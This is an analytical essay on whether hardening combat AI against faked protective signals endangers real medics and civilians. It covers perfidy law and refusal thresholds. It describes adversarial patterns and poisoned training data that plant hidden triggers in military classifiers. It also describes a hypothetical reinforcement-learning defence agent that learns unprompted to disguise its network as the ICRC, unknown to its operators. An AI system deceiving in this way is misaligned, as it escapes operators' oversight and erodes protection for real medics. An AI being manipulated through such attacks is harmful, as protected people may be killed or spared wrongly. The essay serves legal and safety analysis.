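# Whether hardening combat AI against faked protection endangers real civilians and medics

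## Protective signals, perfidy and AI that can refuse to attack

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on medics, the wounded, soldiers who surrender and civilians, and it depends on attackers recognising them. Armed forces are beginning to hand part of that recognition to software. Suppose an armed drone is searching a road for supply trucks and detects a van with a red cross on the roof. If the van is an ambulance, attacking it is unlawful. If it is an ammunition truck with a fake red cross, it is a lawful target and possibly a trap. The drone's software, or the person supervising it, has to decide whether the cross is genuine.

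A protective signal is anything that indicates to an attacker that the law forbids the attack, such as the cross, a white flag, visible wounds, civilian clothes or a digital identifier. Faked protection is such a signal shown by, or produced for, someone or something with no right to it. An AI system makes a refusal when it withholds an attack, or its help with one, because it judges the target protected. Hardening is any change meant to make faked protection trigger fewer refusals. The worry is that a hardened system may also be slower to classify a real ambulance as protected.

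### What the signal has to do with the protection

The law protects medical facilities, vehicles and staff whether or not they display a protective emblem (the red cross, red crescent or red crystal). The emblem only helps the parties identify them, as a paper on medical care in war from the London policy institute Chatham House explains. An unmarked ambulance is therefore as protected as a marked one. Armies sometimes leave medical posts unmarked to avoid revealing camouflaged front-line units. In Afghanistan, after Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and personnel, Danish forces recommended that medics stop displaying the emblem. A machine that looks only for emblems will therefore miss some real medics, even if no enemy has faked an emblem. Carrying a weapon doesn't prove that a medic is fake either, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (United Nations text, 1977) lets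 the staff of a civilian medical unit carry light individual weapons to defend themselves and their patients.

Surrender works differently because the communication itself creates the protection. Article 41 of the Protocol protects anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. This includes a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute earlier can change his status by raising his hands, so there is no earlier protected status for a registry to confirm. The article also covers people whom the attacker "should" recognise as out of the fight in the circumstances, so a soldier may be protected even if a sensor fails to register his gesture. A soldier whose wounds have left him unconscious or unable to defend himself does not need to communicate anything. His protection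 depends on his physical condition, which an attacker may overlook and an enemy may fake.

Civilians have no protective sign. Article 50 defines them as everyone outside the listed categories of fighters, and adds a presumption of protection for people whose status is in doubt. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A classifier identifies them by a pattern, perhaps ordinary movement and the absence of a uniform and a weapon, and a fighter who changes his clothes and hides his rifle can produce much the same pattern.

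### Perfidy, ruses and misuse

Article 37 defines perfidy as leading an enemy to trust that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Its examples are feigning a truce or surrender, wounds or sickness, or civilian status, and falsely using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the conflict. The red cross is not among them, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes improper use of the emblem in its own list.

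The legal definition of perfidy is narrower than the everyday sense of treachery. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an entry in an online legal toolkit from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), sets out four conditions under customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The law of war itself must provide the protection, the act must invite confidence in that protection, the perpetrator must intend to betray that confidence, and an adversary must die or be injured as a result. The ICRC holds that capture also counts under customary law, but the United States disagrees. Neither counts damage to property alone.

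Ruses remain lawful. Article 37 lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, which mislead an enemy without exploiting his respect for legal protection. An inflatable tank that draws a missile is a ruse. The distinction is harder to draw in towns. Sean K. Price, in a 2020 article on perfidy in cyberspace, notes that a soldier may blend into a man-made background such as a city but may not pose as a civilian to hide in a crowd.

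Article 38 separately prohibits improper use of the red cross and the other emblems and signals in the treaties, as well as deliberate misuse of the flag of truce. CCDCOE's *Misuse of established indicators* calls these rules absolute and defines improper use as any use other than the intended one, so a party can breach them without deceiving an enemy or causing a casualty. Price gives the example of a party that goes forward under a flag of truce solely to buy time. This is unlawful even though nobody dies and the rule against killing by perfidy does not apply. The Case Matrix Network, a legal information service, reproduces a commentary that takes further examples from a US Army field manual, such as an observation post in a hospital and an emblem on a vehicle containing ammunition. Criminal liability before the International Criminal Court is narrower because, as Chatham House points out,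 the court's statute requires that the misuse lead to death or serious injury. However, a commentary from the legal research centre CILRAP adds that the crime needs no perfidious intent.

The difference between perfidy and misuse of the emblem matters in practice to a military that wants to be fooled less often by false signs of protection. If an ammunition truck painted with the emblem gets through, the attacker misses a target, but a truck full of explosives with the same paint can kill people at a checkpoint. Chatham House says explicitly that hiding or moving weapons under the emblem is not perfidy. But both trucks can look the same from the air, so a system hardened against the explosive truck will also treat everything that resembles the ammunition truck as suspect.

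Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on rules of engagement, held that manipulating an enemy's information systems into identifying military targets as neutral would be perfidy. Price disagrees, arguing that "adversary" in Article 37 means people, that confidence means human trust, and that computers process information without believing anything. He sides with a minority of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. The majority thought that an attacker who killed officials by making their pacemakers accept false updates would break the rule against perfidy.

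In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei argue that a system can rely on a protective signal in the only sense the law requires. It does so when it classifies an object as protected and therefore holds back a lawful attack. Price's view fits the wording of the rule better, but theirs better fits its purpose, since the damage to real medics is the same whether the fake fooled a gunner or his software.

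The two views are closer than they seem. If an operator reads the machine's output and stands down, a person has believed something false, and Price's test can be satisfied. The disagreement matters most when no human checks the classifier's output before the weapon acts on it, especially if the deceiver displays nothing a human would recognise. The Lieber Institute essay gives the example of a broadcast that seems to be random noise but that the opposing system identifies as a medical convoy. On Price's reading this is not perfidy, and Article 38 may not cover it either, because it uses no recognised emblem or signal.

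### Where a refusal can arise

The components of an AI system that can refuse to attack already exist. Image classifiers are common, armed forces keep no-strike lists of hospitals and other sites that planners must not target, and developers train commercial language models to decline many requests for help with violence. Complete systems are harder to document, and the accounts below are proposals and scenarios.

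A classifier on the weapon itself would stop an attack closer to the target than any other form of refusal. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes an emblem that machines could read at several frequencies. If no operator could check a missile's point of impact, the missile would destroy itself on detecting the emblem. A drone would either request confirmation from its operator or withhold its payload on its own.

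A system further from the target can refuse by recommending against a strike. The Lieber Institute essay opens with a surveillance platform that flags a convoy at dusk as medical, because the vehicles emit humanitarian transponder codes, move as an evacuation would and match entries in a protected registry. The platform recommends non-engagement, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification and withholds the strike. Minutes later the convoy of unmanned carriers releases loitering munitions (drones that circle before diving on a target) and kills defenders. A single successful fake defeats both systems because the second relies on the first one's classification. The essay calls this scenario a "plausible trajectory" and does not claim that anyone has fielded the system.

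A language model that helps staff officers plan could also decline to help with an attack because the target appears to be a clinic. This goes beyond the general refusals of commercial models, and the Lieber Institute scenario contains nothing like it. Such a model would work largely from reports, coordinates and images that other people supply, so an enemy could fake a target's protected status without physically marking a building. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) raises this possibility for targeting in general. Synthetic media can simulate medical personnel or surrendering fighters, and the paper argues that the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets therefore applies when a force verifies its imagery, well before it fires.

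### Two errors

A system that decides whether to believe a protective signal can make two kinds of error. It can attack someone or something whose protection is real (a wrongful attack), or it can spare a lawful target because the protection was faked or because the system misread what it saw (a false refusal).

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes the states of mind behind the human versions of these errors. In "false belief", a combatant mistakes a fighter for a civilian without adequate justification, and the fighter may then attack. The paper ranks this as the most significant threat to the combatant. Its examples of concealment include travelling with a child and spoofing intelligence networks. In "disbelief", the combatant has correctly identified a civilian and has enough evidence to justify the conclusion, but does not accept it. He may distrust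 the source of the information or wonder whether the person has a rifle under their coat.

Hardening a combat AI against faked protective signals could make it disbelieve real ones. A wrongful attack can also happen because a classifier fails to detect a signal, such as a cross covered in mud, and no adjustment for fakes will fix that. When the system does detect a signal, its refusal criteria (the evidence and thresholds that decide when it refuses to attack) determine whether the signal is enough to make it refuse.

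### Four kinds of hardening

The bluntest way to reduce false refusals is to require more evidence before the system refuses to attack. In a simple design, a classifier scores how likely each object is to be protected, and the system refuses when the score reaches a threshold. If engineers raise the threshold and change nothing else, every object with a score between the old value and the new one loses the benefit of refusal, including real ambulances as well as painted trucks. Requiring several cues together has a similar effect. If the system in the convoy scenario had accepted any one of its three cues and was changed to require all three, it would reject some crude fakes, but also an ambulance with a broken transponder. It would still refuse to attack the convoy, which showed all three cues.

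Engineers can instead try to make the system better at telling real from fake. A thermal camera might distinguish a loaded truck from an ambulance, and longer observation might show whether the vehicle ever collects casualties. This changes the scores and can leave the threshold alone, so in principle the system catches more fakes without misclassifying more real medics as fake. It works only to the extent that real and fake differ in something the sensors can measure.

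Authentication requires technical proof that a signal was issued to the person or object showing it. Anyone with paint can copy a red cross, but an authority could issue digital emblems individually and revoke them, as *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* notes. If the system draws no conclusion from missing proof, a painted cross carries the same weight as before, whether or not its user is honest. If the system treats missing proof as a sign of fraud, authentication becomes a demand for more evidence. In either case, a soldier raising his hands or a farmer has no certificate to show.

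The remaining option is to add a step before the decision, such as a warning, a delay or a human check. The drone that asks its operator for confirmation is an example, and *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes the human equivalent, a cautious combatant who doubts what he sees and looks for more evidence. The step gives a real medic another chance to be believed. But if no answer comes, a weapon that fires after the delay has only postponed the error, and one that keeps holding fire gives attackers who are faking protection more time. In the convoy scenario, they needed only a few minutes.

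People who disagree about whether hardening endangers civilians and medics may therefore be arguing about different changes to the machine. Raising the threshold on an unchanged classifier endangers them almost by definition. It is much less obvious that a better sensor does. With authentication or an added check, the danger depends on what happens to people who cannot produce the proof or answer in time. If a procurement target mentions only false refusals, a contractor told to halve them could use any of these four methods, and raising the threshold may only require changing one number.

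## The case that suspicion falls on real civilians and medics

A fake red cross is useful only while the other side respects real ones. If that respect fades, the enemy who painted the fake can switch to another trick, but an ambulance crew still has to drive to the front. The case against hardening rests on this difference in who is harmed. The argument is that attackers spare people because they trust protective signals, and every fake lowers that trust. A system tuned to give these signals less weight cannot fully separate real ones from fakes, so it more often attacks people who display them legitimately and have no better proof to offer.

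The ICRC holds that perfidy damages trust. The claim that hardening an AI system does similar damage is an inference from that view. An engineer could accept everything the ICRC says about perfidy and still doubt that making a classifier harder to fool endangers anyone, so the two claims need separate support.

### Perfidy and trust between enemies

The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law treats the breach of an adversary's confidence as central to perfidy. CCDCOE quotes the study on this point and also cites the ICRC's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, edited by Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann (1987). Most contributors to the commentary had attended the conference on the Protocols in the ICRC's delegation, so they knew the drafting well but were not neutral. The study's rule against perfidy applies in civil wars as well as wars between states, according to *Perfidy*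 in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

*What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?*, by the Ukrainian Red Cross, gives the example of a fighter who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help. By the ICRC's reasoning, this also endangers the next wounded man, because the helper's comrades may now leave him where he lies or shoot him from a distance.

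Delegates made this argument while negotiating Article 37. Ireland, speaking for the sponsors of an amendment, called perfidy a particularly grave crime because much of the Geneva Conventions worked only if combatants had the will to apply them. It said this will depended on each side trusting the other to apply the rules honestly. Kosuke Onishi quotes the statement in *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* (2023) and concludes that belligerents become wary of respecting the law once doing so puts them at a disadvantage. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US military training text, applies the point to individual soldiers, who find it hard to respect protected people if they suspect the enemy of abusing protection.

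These are judgments by lawyers and diplomats about how soldiers behave, and none is backed by a measurement. They are plausible, and killings in past wars by soldiers who suspected a trick lend them some support. But besides trust, soldiers are also restrained by orders, fear of punishment and reluctance to kill, and a fake need not weaken any of these. Other attackers never intended to hold fire. In its 2024 report on the challenges facing humanitarian law, the ICRC calls deliberate violations "far too common" and lists careless targeting as a separate problem. A force that aims at ambulances on purpose would have fired anyway, so hardening can endanger civilians and medics only where an attacker would otherwise have refused to fire.

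In the same report, the ICRC complains that states too easily dismiss the protection of hospitals on the grounds that the enemy is exploiting it. Trust can therefore fall because people believe fakes are more common than they are, and a government criticized for bombing a hospital has a motive to encourage that belief. If engineers harden a system based on what commanders say the enemy is doing, they may endanger medics to guard against fraud that never happened.

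### What the perfidy rule leaves out

If the law deterred fakes, armies would have less reason to harden their AI against them. Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, argues in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014) that states have weakened the rule against perfidy, which was meant to deter them. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which Price quotes, prohibited killing or wounding the enemy "treacherously" but did not define the word. Lawyers understood it to cover breaches of good faith in general. In 1972 the ICRC proposed defining perfidy as any unlawful act that betrayed an enemy's confidence. Onishi recounts that several states found this too ambiguous. They tied the definition to confidence in legal protection. The ICRC also failed to win support for an absolute ban, according to *Treachery and Perfidy*.

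The drafters prohibited perfidy only as a means of killing, injuring or capturing, partly so that a soldier could play dead to save his own life. But this limit also leaves out much of the conduct that makes signals less believable. Watts calls a betrayal of trust that results in no death, injury or capture "simple perfidy", and Article 37 does not prohibit it. He calls a betrayal with any of those results "prohibited perfidy". "Grave perfidy", which the treaty treats as a war crime, requires death or serious injury. The Case Matrix Network's material on the International Criminal Court likewise covers killing and wounding but not capture.

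Watts concludes that the rule no longer adequately protects the law of war as a way for enemies to deal in good faith, and that only a broader prohibition, agreed by states, will stop the erosion. He also claims that a single act of perfidy can permanently end any chance of humanitarian exchange between two sides. That does not hold as a general rule, because perfidy is very old and armies still accept surrenders. He is more persuasive on the narrower point that the prohibition depends on a trick's result, even though a soldier learns from the trick whether or not it succeeds.

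Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, develops that point in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023). He starts with a bargain that encourages fighters to identify themselves. A fighter who wears a distinctive sign and carries his weapons openly makes himself easier to target, and in return his captors may not prosecute him for lawful acts of war. A US court refused that immunity to John Walker Lindh, an American who had joined the Taliban's forces, in part because they typically wore no distinctive sign. But the bargain has gaps. Some states grant prisoner-of-war status to any member of an enemy army, whatever he was wearing. A state that would deny the status may have no domestic criminal law that covers what the prisoner did. And in civil wars, the most common kind of conflict today, members of armed groups have no such immunity even if they identify themselves.

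Corn argues that the crime of perfidy does not fill these gaps, though lawyers often assume it does. A prosecutor has to prove a harmful result, so a fighter whose trick fails goes free whatever he intended. Yet Corn argues that each attempt to kill by feigning protected status weakens the confidence that civilian appearance ought to convey. He would therefore make the attempt itself an offence. The prosecution would have to show that the defendant specifically intended to exploit his enemy's respect for the law to inflict immediate harm. Being captured out of uniform would not be enough.

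Corn's proposal is especially relevant to hardened machines, although he does not make the connection. The better a system is at detecting fakes, the more of them will fail. Suppose a drone correctly identifies a truck full of explosives marked with a painted cross and destroys it before it reaches a checkpoint. Nobody on the drone's side has been killed, hurt or captured, so nobody has committed prohibited perfidy. Article 38 still covers the misuse of the cross, but it would not cover a fighter who had posed as a farmer. The army still records the attempt as a reason for more suspicion. Successful hardening could therefore reduce criminal liability for fakes while armies continued to gather evidence for distrust.

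Making attempted perfidy a crime would close that gap in the law. Its deterrent effect is more doubtful, because Corn himself concedes that states rarely prosecute perfidy and would rarely prosecute attempts. He places more weight on commanders, who would have a clearer duty to stop their troops from posing as civilians. That could help with a disciplined army, but it would do little to stop a group that already sees the tactic as its best chance of survival.

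Even perfect enforcement of the rule against perfidy would not make civilian clothes a reliable sign that someone is a civilian. Under Article 44 of Additional Protocol I, fighters in some situations do not have to distinguish themselves from civilians at all times. They remain combatants if they carry their weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for an attack. Fighters who meet these conditions are not acting perfidiously under the treaty. The United States gave this provision as a main reason for rejecting the Protocol, arguing that it encouraged fighters to hide among civilians. Supporters thought it was the only realistic rule for resistance fighters under occupation, for whom wearing a uniform at all times could be suicidal. An AI system will therefore meet fighters who look like civilians for part of the day without breaking the rule against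 perfidy.

### From distrust to attacks on real medics

In the introduction to its 2024 report, the ICRC warns that if armed forces train algorithms on overly permissive targeting rules, civilians will die faster and in greater numbers. The argument against hardening is similar, but it concerns the evidence a machine must have before it applies a protective rule, rather than the rules themselves. A force could get that requirement wrong even if its rules were strict.

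A combat AI will treat signs of protection the same way after an ambush as before unless people change the system. A commander may order a higher threshold for refusals. Developers may also retrain the classifier on recent footage in which many of the red crosses are on enemy trucks, which leads the model to give a red cross less weight. This can happen without anyone deciding to distrust medics, and the people who approved the new version may know only that it caught more fakes in testing.

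How real medics fare then depends on how much they resemble the fakes. The enemy has an advantage because he can choose which features to copy. If he captures a drone or watches enough strikes, he can work out which cues prevent an attack and supply them. Real medics seldom know which cues the system uses, and their work may keep them from showing those cues. A volunteer who collects wounded neighbours in a farm pickup may drive fast without lights, change direction to avoid shelling and carry no transponder. A well-prepared fake convoy could look more like the system's training examples of an ambulance than he does.

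People who are entitled to protection can do little when a combat AI discounts the signs they show. Law and custom give them the cross, the white flag and raised hands to prove their status, and they have no stronger proof to offer. The ICRC's proposed digital emblem could give some medical services another signal to send, but it would not help a wounded soldier on their own.

This part of the argument holds for a system that discounts a signal without learning anything new about the person who shows it. Even then, the size of the harm depends on how many genuine cases fall near the threshold. An ambulance with several strong cues may keep its protection after a large discount, while the pickup may lose its protection after a small one. The harm would fall mostly on people whose protection was already hard to recognise, including many civilians.

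### When distrust becomes a setting

Soldiers distrusted protective signals long before classifiers existed. Software could change how widely that distrust spreads, how long it lasts and who can notice it. So far, these claims are based on how software works rather than on evidence from a war.

Human suspicion varies between units. A platoon that has just lost someone to a false surrender may shoot the next man who raises his hands, while another platoon ten kilometres away would take him prisoner. If an armed force responds to the same incident by changing the refusal criteria on all its drones, a farmer in a district where nobody has faked protected status faces the same suspicion as people near the ambush and loses the chance of meeting a more trusting soldier.

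The threshold may also stay in place after the enemy stops faking protection, whether because a commander bans the tactic or because his unit withdraws. Soldiers who then meet one real medic after another may become less suspicious, but a threshold stays where it is until somebody changes it. Operators could receive plenty of evidence that it is too low and very little that it is too high. If the system wrongly holds fire on a fake ambulance, they can find out within minutes, when the ambulance opens fire. If it wrongly attacks a real one, the attack may be logged as the successful destruction of an enemy vehicle, particularly if the system's own classification is the only record of what the vehicle was.

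A medic who approaches a nervous checkpoint can slow down, shout or turn back, but she cannot tell from a drone overhead that last week's update requires a second cue, or that her vehicle fails to show it. If clearly marked ambulances keep being hit, medics may conclude that the emblem no longer helps them and remove it, as Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended for a different reason. A smaller share of the remaining emblems would then be genuine, and the next round of data would seem to justify still more suspicion.

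Some of these problems have a remedy that human suspicion lacks. An armed force can reverse a software setting everywhere in a day, limit it to one district or give it an expiry date. It can also run the old and new versions on the same footage and count how many real ambulances each would have attacked. No commander can do that with a frightened platoon, whose suspicions may also spread by rumour. A well-run force can therefore manage the reach and persistence of a setting, though both remain serious problems in a badly run one. Secrecy is harder to fix, because an army that told medics exactly which cues its drones required would also be telling the enemy.

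### Whether better discrimination answers the argument

The strongest reply to the erosion argument is that a system can become both harder to fool and better at recognising real medics. Suppose a drone relies on finding a red cross in an ordinary camera image. It spares trucks with fake crosses and attacks ambulances whose crosses are covered in mud. Engineers then add a thermal camera and train the system to recognise patients on stretchers and the way crews load them. The new version might stop sparing some of the trucks and stop attacking some of the ambulances, reducing both kinds of error.

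The new system still cannot fully separate real from fake, so that premise of the erosion argument remains true. The conclusion no longer follows, though, because the new system may still separate them better than the old one did. To show that hardening endangers medics, critics must show that the hardened system rejects more genuine bearers than the system it replaces. With a new sensor, only testing can settle this.

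Critics can reply that the enemy will adapt, perhaps by loading stretchers into its trucks once it learns about the thermal camera, and that the pressure to raise the threshold will return. That is possible, but the fake now requires more time, equipment and people. If enough deceivers give up, a larger share of the remaining signals will be genuine, and operators will have better reason to believe them. Good discrimination could therefore rebuild some of the trust that perfidy had damaged, a possibility the erosion argument leaves out.

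A better objection concerns how a force uses a more accurate classifier. Commanders can keep wrongful attacks at the same level and sharply cut false refusals, do the reverse, or reduce both by a smaller amount. A contractor judged only on false refusals could use the whole improvement to reduce them, then reduce them further by accepting more attacks on medics. Tests may not reveal this, because soldiers on a training range can stage any number of convincing fakes, while footage of improvised ambulances, frightened families and wounded men is scarcer. A system can therefore score well against staged fakes and still misidentify protected people whom the tests left out.

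### A duty that does not depend on trust

A different reply is that Rule 1 in a list of *customary law rules* prohibits attacks on civilians without making this conditional on the attacker's trust in the enemy. The ICRC calls it a fallacy that one side must comply only if the other does, and warns that the law could not survive the spiral of reprisals that would follow. An army that has encountered many fake ambulances still owes the crews of real ones the same respect.

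The law was once less firm. The Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, condemned anyone who deceived an enemy with flags of protection. But it added, in a passage that Onishi quotes, that such bad faith "may be good cause for refusing to respect such flags". An army could therefore refuse to respect a flag even when people used it honestly. The ICRC's position on reciprocity rules out that justification, but it doesn't contradict the ICRC's view of perfidy, which is about how soldiers tend to act after someone has tricked them rather than what armies owe.

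The legal reply therefore shows that past fakes don't excuse attacks on real medics, but it doesn't rebut the prediction that more medics will be attacked. The legal duty may also have less effect on a machine than on a soldier. A soldier who distrusts a white flag can still remember his orders and hold his fire, whereas a classifier has only its refusal criteria. If these give less weight to the flag, the duty can't affect the result unless a person steps in. To preserve the rule through hardening, a force would have to build it into the approval process, for example by rejecting any update that increased wrongful attacks in tests with real medical vehicles, people surrendering and civilians, however many fakes the update caught.

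## The case that a refusal anyone can trigger will not last

Defenders of stricter refusal criteria doubt that any army would keep rejecting every update harmful to real medics while fake ambulances were killing its own soldiers. They argue that troops will stop relying on a weapon that an enemy can disable by painting a red cross on a vehicle, so commanders will withdraw the weapon or remove the refusal. Real medics would then get no protection from the machine, whereas one with stricter criteria might have stayed in service and spared most of them.

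White, Kwik and Velenczei supply the main premise in their Lieber Institute essay on the fake medical convoy. They describe a "compliance paradox" in which the more faithfully an army builds its systems to respect protected status, the more it exposes itself to an enemy willing to fake that status. In their scenario, the surveillance platform worked as designed, whereas a cruder system that ignored signs of protection might have fired on the convoy and saved the defenders. They argue that if the law did not prohibit this trick as perfidy, states would have a powerful incentive to degrade or disregard protective signals in automated systems.

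They present that incentive as a danger and a reason to read the law broadly, but they do not recommend stricter refusal criteria. Someone who does recommend them predicts from the same incentive that the law will act too slowly to help the next unit that meets a fake convoy, and that the army must therefore choose between a refusal that requires strong evidence and, before long, no refusal at all. The prediction is plausible, but most of these systems are still proposals, and nobody can yet point to a fielded one that lost its refusal this way.

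### Why machines make the trick more valuable

Perfidy by people requires someone willing to drive the truck and be nearby when the shooting starts, which limits how often an enemy can try it. The Lieber Institute essay points out that software removes this limit, because an army can copy a successful deceptive technique to its whole fleet. The convoy in the scenario had no crew, so the enemy risked no drivers by sending it.

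The deceiver also benefits when every drone in an army runs the same classifier, because a signal that saves one truck can save trucks along the whole front until the army changes the software. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes an extreme version in which an enemy who tampers with a model's training data may be able to plant a hidden trigger that later makes the system behave as he wishes. Since an army's systems probably share one base model, that trigger could affect all of them.

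Consistent behaviour is also easier to study. Two sentries may react differently to the same white flag, and an enemy can't be sure which one he will meet. White, Kwik and Velenczei accept that machines may resist some tricks better than people do, because machines feel no fear or pity. But they argue that a system that reliably obeys a rule is vulnerable because an enemy can have its behaviour "mapped and probed". He can change what he shows, watch what the system spares and keep whatever works. If he uses unmanned vehicles, he loses only equipment when an attempt fails.

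He may not need much equipment either. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines an occupying army whose automatic sentry guns shoot villagers carrying toy turtles, because the other side has printed the turtles with a pattern that the guns' software classifies as a rifle. The other side needed only a 3D printer and a talented technical team. The scenario is based on an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle, with about 90% certainty, even when they rotated it.

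The same technique could produce refusals. Kwik's examples include sunglasses that lead an autonomous tank to classify soldiers as ICRC staff, and a pattern that makes a surveillance system falsely detect dozens of civilians around a military site. In the second case the enemy fakes the presence of civilians rather than disguising himself, and the attacker holds back for fear of killing too many of them.

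Engineered patterns of this kind often produce the wrong answer with high confidence, as the turtle did. Raising the confidence threshold, the simplest form of hardening, may therefore stop clumsy fakes but not the most capable deceivers, whom the compliance paradox gives an army most reason to fear.

The uniformity of software also helps the army being deceived, because it can correct every copy at once. Kwik uses the war in Ukraine to show how quickly the two sides adapt. Ukraine used acoustic sensors to locate low-flying Russian drones, Russia muffled the drones, and Ukraine adjusted its detection algorithms. A fake ambulance that ends in an ambush reveals the deception, so the same trick may work only a few times. One that only carries supplies past the drones can go unnoticed for months, because in the records it looks like a real ambulance that the system rightly spared. Engineers will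 therefore learn soonest about the fakes most likely to turn their commanders against a refusal, and the fakes that last will cause the least outrage, which complicates the forecast that the refusal will not last.

### Systems that might learn to fake protection themselves

The deceivers discussed so far have been people who set out to deceive. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, ask whether software could come up with this deception on its own. (IHL is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict.) They consider agents that defend military networks against cyberattack, a use of AI that had seemed to raise few legal problems.

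Developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and keeps those that bring it closer to a goal. Suppose the goal is to minimise successful attacks. The agent may learn from past data that attackers hit ICRC-linked systems less often, or it may draw on the many web pages describing the ICRC's protected status. Many of these agents can already deploy decoys that imitate other systems. If making its own network look like the ICRC's reduces attacks from an opponent who obeys the law, the agent has found a good solution. Its designers need not have programmed the deception, and its operators may not know about it.

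Kwik and Wiese reason from abilities that such agents have or are likely to have, and they report no experiment in which an agent posed as the ICRC. An agent also has to encounter the reward for doing so before it can learn from it. If its simulated opponents attack everything regardless of the label, posing as the ICRC brings no benefit and training does not reinforce it. The risk is greater for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, against real opponents who do hold back from attacking the ICRC.

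The law would treat the result unevenly. Perfidy requires an intent to deceive, which the operators would lack. The absolute prohibition on misusing the red cross would still apply, and Kwik and Wiese think it makes no difference that the operators never intended the misuse, or that it deceived only a machine. But lawyers dispute what counts as a protected sign on a network, where an agent might imitate an internet address or a pattern of metadata without displaying a cross. An agent that posed as an ordinary civilian network purely for defence would probably break neither rule.

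The proposed remedies are authenticated emblems and additional training to stop agents from imitating signs, domains and addresses that people have put off limits. That training could move the damage from medical signals to civilian ones, because an agent that may not imitate the ICRC could use the next most useful disguise, perhaps a civilian company.

If this happened, an attacker's systems would encounter more and more false ICRC sites and have the same statistical reason to discount real ones as if an enemy commander had ordered the deception. But there would be no order for a commander to withdraw. Threats of prosecution might deter a person but would have no effect on the agent, though they could make its owners check what it had learned.

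### Whether anyone can betray a machine

Article 37 can deter attacks like the convoy's only if it covers the deception of machines. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, and two of the three people now arguing for that reading previously took a different view.

In 2024 Kwik, like Price, preferred to read "adversary" in that article as a human being. Machines, he wrote, "cannot be fooled into anything", because they only carry out their programming. He also described an alternative view that treats the system as an extension of its owner's will, so deceiving the machine counts as deceiving the owner. He thought perfidy was easier to argue when the system's output had misled a human operator.

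Velenczei's *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* reaches a similar conclusion. She discusses a scenario from the military lawyer William Boothby in which a weapon holds fire at a white flag and an enemy exploits this to attack. The enemy has invited confidence, but she doubts that the weapon can hold the belief he would be betraying. She judges an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived under the article "highly limited, if not impossible", but notes a debate about whether its decisions might count as a functional form of belief.

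The functional reading that the two later defended with White uses a deliberately narrow definition. One system must simulate a sign of protection to deceive the enemy's system for recognising such signs, and the enemy's system must comply as a result, for example by withholding fire. The deceiver must then exploit this compliance to harm people. The humans who design, deploy or direct the deceiving system must also act in bad faith, so the definition excludes an agent that learns the trick on its own.

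There is also a practical reason to read the article as covering only human victims. A court that stretched perfidy to cover every deception of a sensor would threaten ordinary electronic warfare, which has always depended on misleading machines. But Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015) observe in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* that the law does not make clear whether to judge the betrayal of confidence objectively or subjectively. If the test is objective, a court could ask what the false signal was designed to make the other side do, and the machine's lack of beliefs would matter less.

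If only humans can be victims of perfidy, a law-abiding enemy could try to get explosive drones past an automated defence by giving his vehicles the movements and radio traffic of fleeing civilians, as long as no person relied on the disguise. He still could not use a red cross, because separate rules prohibit misusing emblems. Since deceiving a human supervisor would be perfidy, he would do better to target defences without one, which are the least able to detect the deception. A defender who knew this would have most reason to discount civilian appearance, and civilians have no emblem to show instead.

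Under the functional reading, that attack is perfidy if it kills someone. The enemy may still hide his vehicles from the sensors or camouflage them as terrain. On either reading, Article 37 also does not prohibit him from using a civilian appearance only to move supplies.

It also gives an enemy a reason not to ask why a trick works. An enemy who sews a printed patch onto his uniforms can see that the tank ignores his soldiers, but he usually can't see whether it classified them as civilians, as ICRC staff or as nothing at all. Kwik distinguishes a deceiver who deliberately makes the system apply a protected label from one who only wants it to stop detecting soldiers, and thinks intent is easier to establish in the first case. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect states to claim that a deception was an unforeseen by-product of machine learning. To test that claim, investigators would probably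 need access to the deceiving system and its design history, which an enemy would be unlikely to provide during a war.

No reading of Article 37 will restrain a force that ignores the law. The functional reading would have most effect in states whose lawyers review new weapons before use, as Article 36 of the Protocol requires of its parties. A reviewer who accepted that reading would have to reject a drone designed to make enemy software classify it as medical just before it attacked, while one who thought that machines have no confidence to betray might approve the drone if it displayed no recognised emblem. The functional reading would therefore bring a modest gain by stopping some fakes before they were used.

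### A weapon with one narrow rule

Defenders of restraint had considered enemy abuse before these legal essays appeared. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed giving ordinary weapons a small capacity to refuse, which they called minimally-just AI, or MinAI. A human would still choose the target, but the weapon would abort the strike if it perceived a protected symbol or site, a signal of surrender or someone out of the fight. MinAI would only cancel attacks. They contrasted it with more ambitious designs such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which tries to judge whether an attack is permissible overall, including whether the expected harm is proportionate. They thought existing technology could support MinAI, and asked why a missile that can find its target should be unable to recognise a red cross and abort.

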